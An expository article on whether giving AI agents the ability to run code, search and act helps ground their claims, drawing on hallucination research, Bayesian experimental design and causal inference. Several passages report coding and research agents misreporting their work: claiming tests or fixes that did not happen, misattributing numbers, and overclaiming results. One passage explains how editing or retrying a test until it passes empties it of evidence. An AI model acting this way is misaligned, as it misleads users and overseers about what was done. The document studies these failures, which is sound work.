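# Experiment access as a route to grounded belief in AI agents

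## What experiment access is and which errors it is meant to prevent

Experiment access is the ability of an AI agent to run code, query a tool or act in an environment and see the outcome. A coding assistant that can run a program's tests has it, unlike a chatbot that can only write replies. Developers give agents this access mainly so that they can get work done, but an agent can also use it to check whether something it is about to assert is true. It is an empirical question whether agents do this and whether it makes their statements more reliable. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of false statement.

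### Language models, agents and traces

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first fit it to a very large body of writing, so that it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and then train it to follow instructions. By itself it produces only text. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that passes on the model's actions and returns the results. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, memory, permission limits and a sandbox among its parts. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent's actions should have no outside effect.

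A model acts by calling a tool, which *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. In the paper's example, a model asked about the weather writes "It is" and then the name of a weather tool. The scaffold recognises the call and interrupts the writing, a server runs the tool and returns "sunny", and the model continues writing.

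The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, actions and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. A flight-booking agent may end its trace with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Formal descriptions of agents include this gap. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. The environment has a true state that the agent never sees directly. After each action, the agent updates its estimate of that state, called its belief state, using the previous estimate, its memory, any reward and its latest observation. In the paper's smart-home example, the command to turn off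 the lights works 90% of the time, and a network or system fault leaves them on the other 10%. An agent that reports the lights are off only because it sent the command will be wrong one time in ten. Reading a light sensor afterwards would catch most of those errors.

### Why models state falsehoods fluently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

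Their explanation starts with the initial fitting to text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nothing else in the training text helps a model to work one out, and a wrong date reads exactly like the right one. To make this precise, they compare writing statements with sorting them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, and use the model as a sorter: call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. Then

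err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, m is the rate at which the sorting goes wrong, and V is the set of valid statements. δ is the difference between the probability that the model puts on statements above the threshold and the probability that the training text puts on them. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small too after the initial training. The bound is then roughly err ≥ 2m. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

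Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that can search, so access to a tool does not by itself remove the incentive to guess.

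Models make errors because they lack knowledge, but also because they build on their own earlier mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave wrong answers and then defended them with further false claims, though they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes respectively. A tool result can in principle interrupt this process because it adds text that the model did not write.

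### Four errors

People use "hallucination" for several errors that access affects in different ways.

The birthday is an invented fact, meaning a statement about the world that nothing the model had seen supports. An invented action is a false statement about the agent's own work, such as "I ran the tests" when the trace contains no test run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a less blatant case. An agent reported that it had updated seven places with a tooltip, including a chart button. It had built the tooltip and imported it into the right file, but had never attached it to the button. Invented facts, actions and results are all fabrication.

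Misattribution is reporting a real result as if it came from a different experiment, measure or run. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, compared papers by AI research agents with the files the agents left behind. One paper reported a score of 0.1000 for one component. That number occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting, and human annotators judged that the value belonged to something other than the result described.

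An overclaim is a conclusion stronger than the recorded result supports. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging, tested it with a mock client in place of the real services, and saw it start in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

These errors are not always easy to tell apart. When an agent reports a number that is missing from its files, it may have made the number up or computed it without saving it, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues decline to call such numbers fabricated. Inference raises a similar difficulty. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) sorts an agent's claims by source, including direct tool output, inference from that output, outside testimony and no evidence. "Alice seems stressed about the project" may be a fair inference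 from her emails, but it is an overclaim if the agent presents it as something the email tool returned.

The distinctions matter because access may fix one error and leave or even create another. Looking up a birthday can replace an invented date with the right one. But running experiments gives an agent results of its own that it can misattribute or exaggerate. In the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, misattributed numbers far outnumbered those with no source in the files. Access also makes invented actions more believable. "I ran the tests" is obviously false from a chatbot that cannot run anything, but it is plausible from an agent with a command line, so somebody has to check the trace.

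### Grounded belief

A grounded belief is a claim that an agent makes because of evidence and would change if the evidence were different. An outside observer can test for this by changing the evidence, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the claim changes too.

In an example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), an agent was asked where the founder of Cedar Museum was born and answered Bellhaven. The experimenters then deleted the passage about the birthplace but kept the one naming Mara Lin as founder. The agent now correctly replied that the evidence identified the founder but did not give her birthplace. A grounded claim should also stay the same when only the wording of the evidence changes, and the success rate across the paper's paraphrase tests was 92.21%.

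*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) uses the same idea to score medical recommendations. The experimenters write down in advance how a recommendation should change when they alter the case. A second model gives 1 for a correct update, 0.5 if the tested model acknowledged the alteration but kept its recommendation, and 0 for no change. For an agent, the experimenters can alter what a tool returns.

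A claim can be true without being grounded in evidence. A model that learned the capital of France in training may keep answering Paris whatever a search returns, so its answer is correct but doesn't depend on the search. A grounded claim can also be false, because whoever selects the evidence can mislead an agent that follows it. In the matched experiments of *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026), changing which ordinary documents an agent saw steered its decisions, but changing only their order did not.

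None of this settles whether models have beliefs in a fuller sense. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who offers a test based on consistent answers, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use of a model's internal representations. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that a system can represent the world without believing anything, since belief is a distinct kind of representation whose standard of correctness is truth.

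### Three kinds of access

What a test can establish depends on whether its answer comes from a stored record, a computation or the world. This division loosely follows the tool categories of Wang and colleagues, who also point out that one tool can belong to several categories. A database query, for example, can read data, calculate with it or change it.

Search engines, databases and document collections return what somebody stored earlier. A query can show whether the record contains a statement, which is enough to catch many invented facts. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title, and none had searched the web. A query cannot show that the record is correct or up to date, and it cannot help with anything nobody has written down. An empty result also does not prove that what was searched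 for doesn't exist.

A calculator, a program interpreter or a test suite works out what follows from the inputs it is given. In an example from *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, and a calculator returns 0.29. The calculator does the division but doesn't check whether 400 people passed. Willison (2025) observes in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that a call to an invented function produces an error as soon as anyone runs the program. Code that runs without errors may still do the wrong thing.

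Acting on the world means doing something like restarting the live server, placing the order or changing the temperature of a reaction, then observing what happens. This lets an agent find out whether something works under real conditions of use. It also lets the agent set a variable itself and see what follows, instead of watching the variable change for unknown reasons. The plugin passed a computational test when it started with a mock client, but failed a test in the world when it hung with the real services. Tests in the world tend to be slower and noisier than computation, and they can have side effects. A single trial shows only what happened once, and no trial can cover conditions the agent cannot reproduce.

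### From ReAct and Toolformer to current agents

Current agent designs owe much to work from 2022 and 2023. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) put a few worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing the model itself. In each example, a person alternated between a written thought, an action and an observation. The model then worked through new questions in the same format. It could search for a Wikipedia page and see the first five sentences, look up a phrase within the page, or finish with an answer.

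ReAct was compared with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing with no outside source. ReAct did better on FEVER, a set of claims to verify (60.9% against 56.3%), but worse on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%). The best scores on both came from combining ReAct with a version of chain-of-thought that takes a majority vote over many attempts.

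Yao and colleagues then classified 200 of the HotpotQA attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, which cannot happen to a model without search. The sample is small and the model is old, but this is an early and quite clear case in which access removed one kind of error and other kinds made up a larger share of the failures.

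A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributes ReAct's success on planning tasks to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the tasks, not to the alternation of thought and action. This weakens ReAct's claims about planning but does not directly affect the count of invented facts in the Wikipedia task.

Schick and colleagues trained tool use into the model. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, then executed the calls and kept only those that satisfied

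L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ measures how badly the model predicts the following words given the call and its result. L⁻ is the same measure without the result, calculated both with and without the call, using the lower value. A call was kept if its result lowered this measure by at least the threshold τ, meaning that it made the following words easier to predict. After training on the calls that were kept, Toolformer could use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. On three sets of fill-in-the-fact questions, it beat the best of the GPT-J versions without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points. It also beat GPT-3, a model about 26 times its size.

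This still falls short of testing a claim. The filter favoured calls that helped to predict existing text, and in the experiments Toolformer could make only one call per input, so it could not follow up a surprising result. Current coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex edit files, run tests and revise their work after a failure, over many rounds. Research agents run whole studies. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed, nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems, running experiments and writing papers, and each agent's median run lasted between 1.3 and 19.5 hours.

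### Choosing, running, reading and reporting a test

To find out whether a claim is true with any of these tools, the agent chooses a test, runs it, reads the result and reports it. Cases from Yang and colleagues show how a false statement can arise at different steps.

In one case, a program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to create them and announced that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. Restarting the server would have been a discriminating test, meaning one whose outcome is likely to differ depending on whether the claim is true. The user, not the agent, restarted it, and the same errors came back. The routine the agent relied on was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

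Another agent did run a suitable check, using a tool that inspects code for errors and bad formatting, but kept only the summary line of the output. That line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent took this to mean "All clean", but the tool can print the same summary along with a list of problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

A third agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported the service as "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but its output showed an older version of the code, because the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

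## Why a test can tell an agent more than its own reasoning

The health check in the last example would have passed whichever version of the code was running, so passing was no evidence that the new version was live. Bayes' rule gives the exact amount a result should change a belief, which depends on how much more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### Updating on a result

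Odds are another way to write a probability. A belief of 70% has odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

P(C | r) / P(not C | r) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(r | C) / P(r | not C)]

C is the claim, r is the result and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds after seeing the result. The first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the claim.

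Suppose an agent is 70% sure that its patch fixes a bug. It runs a test that passes 95% of the time if the patch is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong, perhaps because the test rarely triggers the bug. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so it raises the odds from 2.33 to 2.77 and the agent's belief to about 73%. If the test instead passed only 10% of the time when the patch was wrong, the same "passed" result would have a ratio of 9.5 and would raise the odds to about 22 and the belief to about 96%.

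A failure of the first test would lower the belief to about 37%, and a failure of the second to about 11%. So the weak test can give strong evidence, but only when it fails, which happens less than 10% of the time. Matching one pass on the strong test would take about thirteen passes on independent, equally weak tests. The tests must be independent because an agent that repeats the same deterministic test learns nothing after the first run.

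Reasoning without a test can also change a belief, and sometimes should. An ideal Bayesian would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows, but a real agent may reread its patch and notice a mistake. We can treat the outcome of this review as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. But a model that misread the code when it wrote the patch may well misread it again when it checks. If so, it will approve wrong patches nearly as often as right ones, and its approval will be weak evidence that a patch is correct. The result of running the program doesn't depend on how the model read the code, although a test written by the same model might.

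In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong attempt affects the next one. They had 11 reasoning models solve problems from scratch, and then again after being shown one or two wrong solutions and told to check each one first. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 hardly changed (89% to 88%). Labelling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect in the open models. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. Stronger models seem to be much less affected, so the case for testing is weaker for them on problems they can check by reasoning alone, but no model can work out by reasoning alone whether a particular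 server has restarted.

Bayes' rule describes how an agent should update its beliefs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate the rule when they answer without reasoning, but come much closer to following it when they can reason and run code.

### Expected information gain

The likelihood ratio applies once a result is in. To choose between tests beforehand, an agent needs to know how much each is likely to teach it. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review the standard measure, expected information gain:

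EIG(ξ) = E_y { H[p(θ)] − H[p(θ | y, ξ)] }

Here ξ is the experiment, y is its outcome, and θ is what the agent wants to learn, such as whether the patch is right. The agent's belief about θ is p(θ) before the experiment and p(θ | y, ξ) afterwards. H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty as the negative of the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm. It is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 for certainty. E_y averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by how probable the agent considers it before the experiment.

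A 70% belief has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The weak test has an expected information gain of about 0.04 bits and the strong test about 0.55, roughly fifteen times as much. Averaged over outcomes, the gain can never be negative, but a single result can leave the agent less certain than before. For instance, a failure on the weak test moves the belief from 70% to 37%, which is closer to an even chance.

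The same quantity can be written as

EIG(ξ) = H[p(y | ξ)] − E_θ { H[p(y | ξ, θ)] }

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. A good experiment is therefore one whose outcome the agent cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the answer to its question. For a coin toss, both terms are equally high, so the result gives the agent no information about the patch.

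These calculations depend on the agent's estimates of how likely each outcome is. If the agent believes that a wrong patch passes a test 10% of the time when the true figure is 80%, it will choose that weak test over better ones and then claim 96% confidence when only 73% is warranted. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge this and say that simpler rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model of the experiment.

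The true explanation may also be missing from the agent's list, and Bayes' rule only moves probability among explanations that are on it. In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a conventional program weighs the candidate explanations and picks experiments using an approximation to expected information gain. When even the best candidate predicts badly, the program prompts a language model to propose new explanations.

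### Choosing where to look

Choosing its own tests can save an agent a lot of work. Suppose a program handles every input smaller than some size w and crashes on all others. The agent wants to locate w closely enough to be wrong about at most a fraction ε of inputs. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* starts with the abstract form of this problem, a threshold on a line.

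A passive learner sees the results for inputs drawn at random. It knows only that the crash threshold w lies between the largest input that worked and the smallest that crashed. With m random inputs, the width of this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so finding w to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε inputs. An active learner can try the input in the middle of the gap. Each trial halves the gap, so the learner needs only about log₂(1/ε) trials. For ε = 0.001, this is about 1,000 random examples against 10 chosen ones, ignoring constant factors. Programmers use the same search to find which of a thousand successive changes broke a program.

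Each trial in the middle of the gap has an expected information gain of one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can give, because both answers are equally likely. A random input usually falls outside the gap, where the learner already knows what will happen and gains nothing.

The advantage can disappear when the rule is only slightly more complicated. Suppose the program crashes only within a narrow band covering a thousandth of the inputs, and the band could be in any of a thousand places. Each unsuccessful trial rules out one place, so the agent must try about half of them to have an even chance of finding the band, however cleverly it chooses. If the band covers a tenth of the inputs, about ten random trials should hit it, and two binary searches will then find its edges. Dasgupta proves that the number of trials can range from order log(1/ε) to order 1/ε within a single class of rules,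 depending on which rule is true. The kinds of test available also matter. In one of his examples, mixing in a small amount of a second type of data point restores the logarithmic rate, because those points split the difficult candidates in half.

Noise can be just as damaging. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, set out what earlier work had established:

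- If each answer is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, and the true rule is among those the learner considers, the exponential saving survives.
- If answers can be arbitrarily close to coin flips, it does not. To learn which way a coin leans when its bias is only ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, or a million for ε = 0.001.
- If the true rule is not among those considered, the saving can vanish even when every answer is correct.

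Choosing queries still helps under noise, but the advantage is no longer exponential. Let η be the error rate of the best available rule and d a measure of how rich the class of rules is. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) gives lower bounds on the order of dη²/ε² for chosen queries and dη/ε² for random ones, which differ by a factor of η. Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that an active learner can achieve this kind of saving for every class of rules. If the best rule errs 5% of the time, the saving is about twentyfold, which is useful but much smaller than the reduction from 1,000 to 10.

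Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recover the exponential saving by allowing the learner to abstain. Each abstention counts as a loss of 0.49, slightly less than the average loss of 0.5 from guessing. For the threshold problem, the number of queries then grows only as the square of log(1/ε), whatever the noise. The learner no longer has to query cases that are nearly coin flips.

### Intervening instead of observing

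There are some questions an agent cannot answer no matter how much it observes. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease and its symptom. A table of how often each combination of the two occurs doesn't show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

Suppose a disease causes a symptom. The disease's severity, X, has mean 0 and variance 1, and the symptom is Y = X plus independent noise of variance 1. In a second model, the symptom causes the disease. Y has mean 0 and variance 2, and X = Y/2 plus independent noise of variance 0.5. If everything is normally distributed, the two models give the same joint distribution of X and Y, so no amount of passive data can separate them without further assumptions. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) derives the general formula for such pairs. A drug that acts directly on the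 symptom and lowers every patient's Y by 2 would separate the models, because severity would stay the same in the first and fall by 1 in the second.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, write P(Y | X = x) for the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for its distribution when someone sets X to x. Setting a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both rise in hot weather, so low sales are a sign of low crime. Closing the ice cream shops would break the link between sales and temperature and leave crime unchanged.

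An agent looking after a web service may notice that responses are slow whenever clients send many repeat requests. The repeats may be overloading the server, clients may be repeating their requests because the server is slow, or a failing disk may be causing both. Blocking repeat requests for a minute would distinguish the first explanation from the other two, while reading more logs might not.

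Interventions are not always necessary. We know without an experiment that changing a sprinkler's settings will not change the season, an example from *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017). Observational data can also be enough when an investigator knows the causal structure and has measured the common causes. In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, the pooled records make a drug look harmful, but weighting the recovery rates for men and women by each sex's share of the population gives 83.2% recovery with the drug and 78.2% without. This calculation assumes that sex is the right variable to adjust for, and Pearl argues that nobody can verify such causal assumptions without experimental control.

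Interventions also rest on the assumption that setting the variable changes nothing else important. If an agent changes a setting, restarts the server and sees the errors stop, the restart itself may have fixed them. Restarting with the old setting would be a useful control.

### When a model takes its own output as evidence

An agent's own actions are interventions, but a model trained to predict text may not treat them that way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this can produce false beliefs even in a model that predicts its training data perfectly.

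In one example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert was told. The model predicts well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. After the expert chooses box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize, since the choice reveals where the prize is.

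When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it infers that the prize is in box 1 and predicts success with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half. It would have predicted success with the same certainty if it had picked box 2.

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the chosen box and o what the model finds inside. The two ways of updating are

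P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second line omits P(a | θ), the term that treats the choice as a clue to the location. The model can then learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time. They show three runs of twenty rounds for each way of updating. When the imitator treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two runs. In one of these, it chose the same machine nineteen times and won only five rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

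A language model may treat its own confident guess as evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that cannot identify a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". In ordinary text, the name would be good evidence, because people who name an author have usually looked at the paper. The model gives its own guess the same weight and builds on it. This is one possible explanation for the snowballing errors that Zhang and colleagues observed.

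More data of the same kind would not help, because the recordings never show what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues suggest training in which the model acts and an expert then reveals what the right action would have been. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its own actions also removes the delusion, without an expert. Developers already train assistants partly on their own outputs, so current models are probably less prone to the delusion than a pure text predictor would be in theory.

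In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers over many turns, and rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model saw in its own history, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Making the model larger did not help, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. The affected models may have been imitating a careless transcript without believing it, so this is not quite the delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, but it does show that a model's own output can lead it into further errors.

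Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be small when observations reveal a lot about the hidden facts. It should be large when observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more. Experiment access matters because a tool's output is an observation. If the agent guesses "Maxwell" and then opens the paper, it can correct the guess from the title page.

### When a test grounds a claim

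A test can ground a claim only if its likely results differ depending on whether the claim is true. Otherwise the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even an honest, careful reading of the result should barely change the agent's belief. The agent also has to predict roughly how the test would behave if the claim were false, a skill researchers can measure separately.

The outcome must also be independent of the agent's wishes. If the agent edits the strong test, or retries it under easier conditions, so that half of all failures become passes, a right patch passes 97.5% of the time and a wrong one 55%. The likelihood ratio drops from 9.5 to about 1.8, and a pass justifies only about 81% confidence that the patch is right, instead of 96%. If the agent can turn every failure into a pass, a pass is no evidence at all. Choosing which test to run, as in a binary search, is harmless as long as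 the program determines the result.

Finally, the agent has to read the result and use it, which agents sometimes fail to do. If an agent would announce "fixed" whether the test passed or failed, the test doesn't ground its claim, and a user who sees only the announcement learns nothing from knowing that the agent ran a test.

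## Looking up facts: searches and tool queries as tests

Searching a library catalogue for a dissertation's title is a good test of whether the dissertation is real or made up by a model, because the catalogue probably lists it if it's real and almost certainly doesn't if it's made up. Researchers have built such searches into loops in which a model drafts an answer, looks for evidence about it and revises it.

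### How a checking loop works

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this approach on general-knowledge questions. The model drafts an answer from memory. It is then prompted to find what is wrong with the answer, and it writes a Google query to check it. The software opens the top result and returns at most 400 characters from the page. After up to seven such exchanges, the model writes a critique of whether the draft is plausible and supported by the evidence, then writes a new answer. The whole process runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the answer stays the same twice in a row.

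A short answer can go through this loop as a single claim, but a long one has to be split up first. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes a checker in which ChatGPT extracts claims of at most 15 words and replaces unclear pronouns so that each claim makes sense alone. The model then writes two search queries for each claim, reads the returned snippets and labels the claim true or false.

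Gou and colleagues scored answers out of 100 by their word overlap with a reference answer. Across three sets of 500 questions, the loop raised ChatGPT's average score by 7.7 points. The gain was only 2.3 points when the model had the same prompts but had to write the evidence itself instead of searching. For an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, the gain was 5.6 points with search and zero without it. These models are long out of date, but the comparison is clean because only the source of the evidence changed.

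Even with search, the loop made some right answers wrong. On one of the three sets, revision raised the share of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the reference from 51.8% to 62.0%. Revising only the wrong drafts would have raised it to 69.6%, so the loop must have spoiled right answers to about 8% of the questions.

The benefit of a lookup also depends on the type of claim. Chern and colleagues had GPT-4 check 233 general-knowledge claims, and its accuracy was 80% from memory and 84% with search. On 186 citations, most of them false, accuracy rose from 45% to 98% when the checker could look up titles in Google Scholar. Only 23% of the citations that GPT-4 approved from memory were correct. False citations are hard to spot from memory because they read just like real ones, but they are easy to catch by searching an index.

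### Checking from memory

A model can go through the same steps without a search engine. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, which wrote questions about its own draft, answered them from memory and revised the draft. In one example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. It then writes the question of where she was born, answers Chicago and removes her. On 56 list questions of this type, wrong names fell from an average of 2.95 per question to 0.68, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

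This procedure brings in no new evidence. It seems to help because the model had learned more than its drafts showed. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. It did better when it couldn't see its draft, because otherwise it tended to repeat the draft's mistakes. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. But questions can't recover facts the model never learned, and Perplexity, which uses search, still did better on the rarest facts in biographies.

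Results for reasoning problems were worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Some earlier papers had reported gains because the experimenters stopped the reviews whenever the answer was already right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

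Newer models do better, particularly when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. When the models reviewed their answers without tools, they corrected about two thirds of their errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had a net gain of only about one point, because it corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

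Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning, which would leave less for a separate review to do. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without special training in reasoning could recover from errors that experimenters inserted into their working. However, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, past some point, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy in small models, including small reasoning models.

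### Error rates with and without search

The best evidence on search comes from giving the same model the same questions with search on and off. The simplest case is SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have one undisputed answer. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists gpt-5-thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, as 55% right and 40% wrong without browsing, which means it abstained on about 5% of the questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model was 95.1% accurate on SimpleQA with web search. This is close to the ceiling, since about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty.

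Longer answers contain many claims, so researchers usually measure the share that are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) charts this share with and without browsing on several tests, including FActScore, in which models write biographies.

For a harder test, Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and a second model generated two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge searched for each source, read any it found, and marked the claim as an error if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions.

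| Test | Model | Errors without search | Errors with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking | 40% | at most 4.9% |
| FActScore | gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| FActScore | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the error rate in every row, by about a third to nearly nine tenths. The rates can't be compared between tests, because HalluHard's questions cover obscure topics and a true claim counts as an error there if the cited source doesn't support it. The judge is also imperfect. It matched human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed on 92.5%.

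Ordinary use falls in between. On real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

A model without search can also avoid errors by declining to answer. On SimpleQA, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of the questions and wrong on 26%, because it abstained on about half. More recent models also vary in how often they abstain. On a set of hard factual questions without search, Claude Mythos Preview was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

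Search also helps less when a question is hard because of the reasoning it requires. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.5% with them, according to figures in a Hacker News thread on Anthropic's system card.

### Errors that remain with search on

On HalluHard's research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a nonexistent or wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Claims that the cited source did not support also became less frequent but remained common, falling from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

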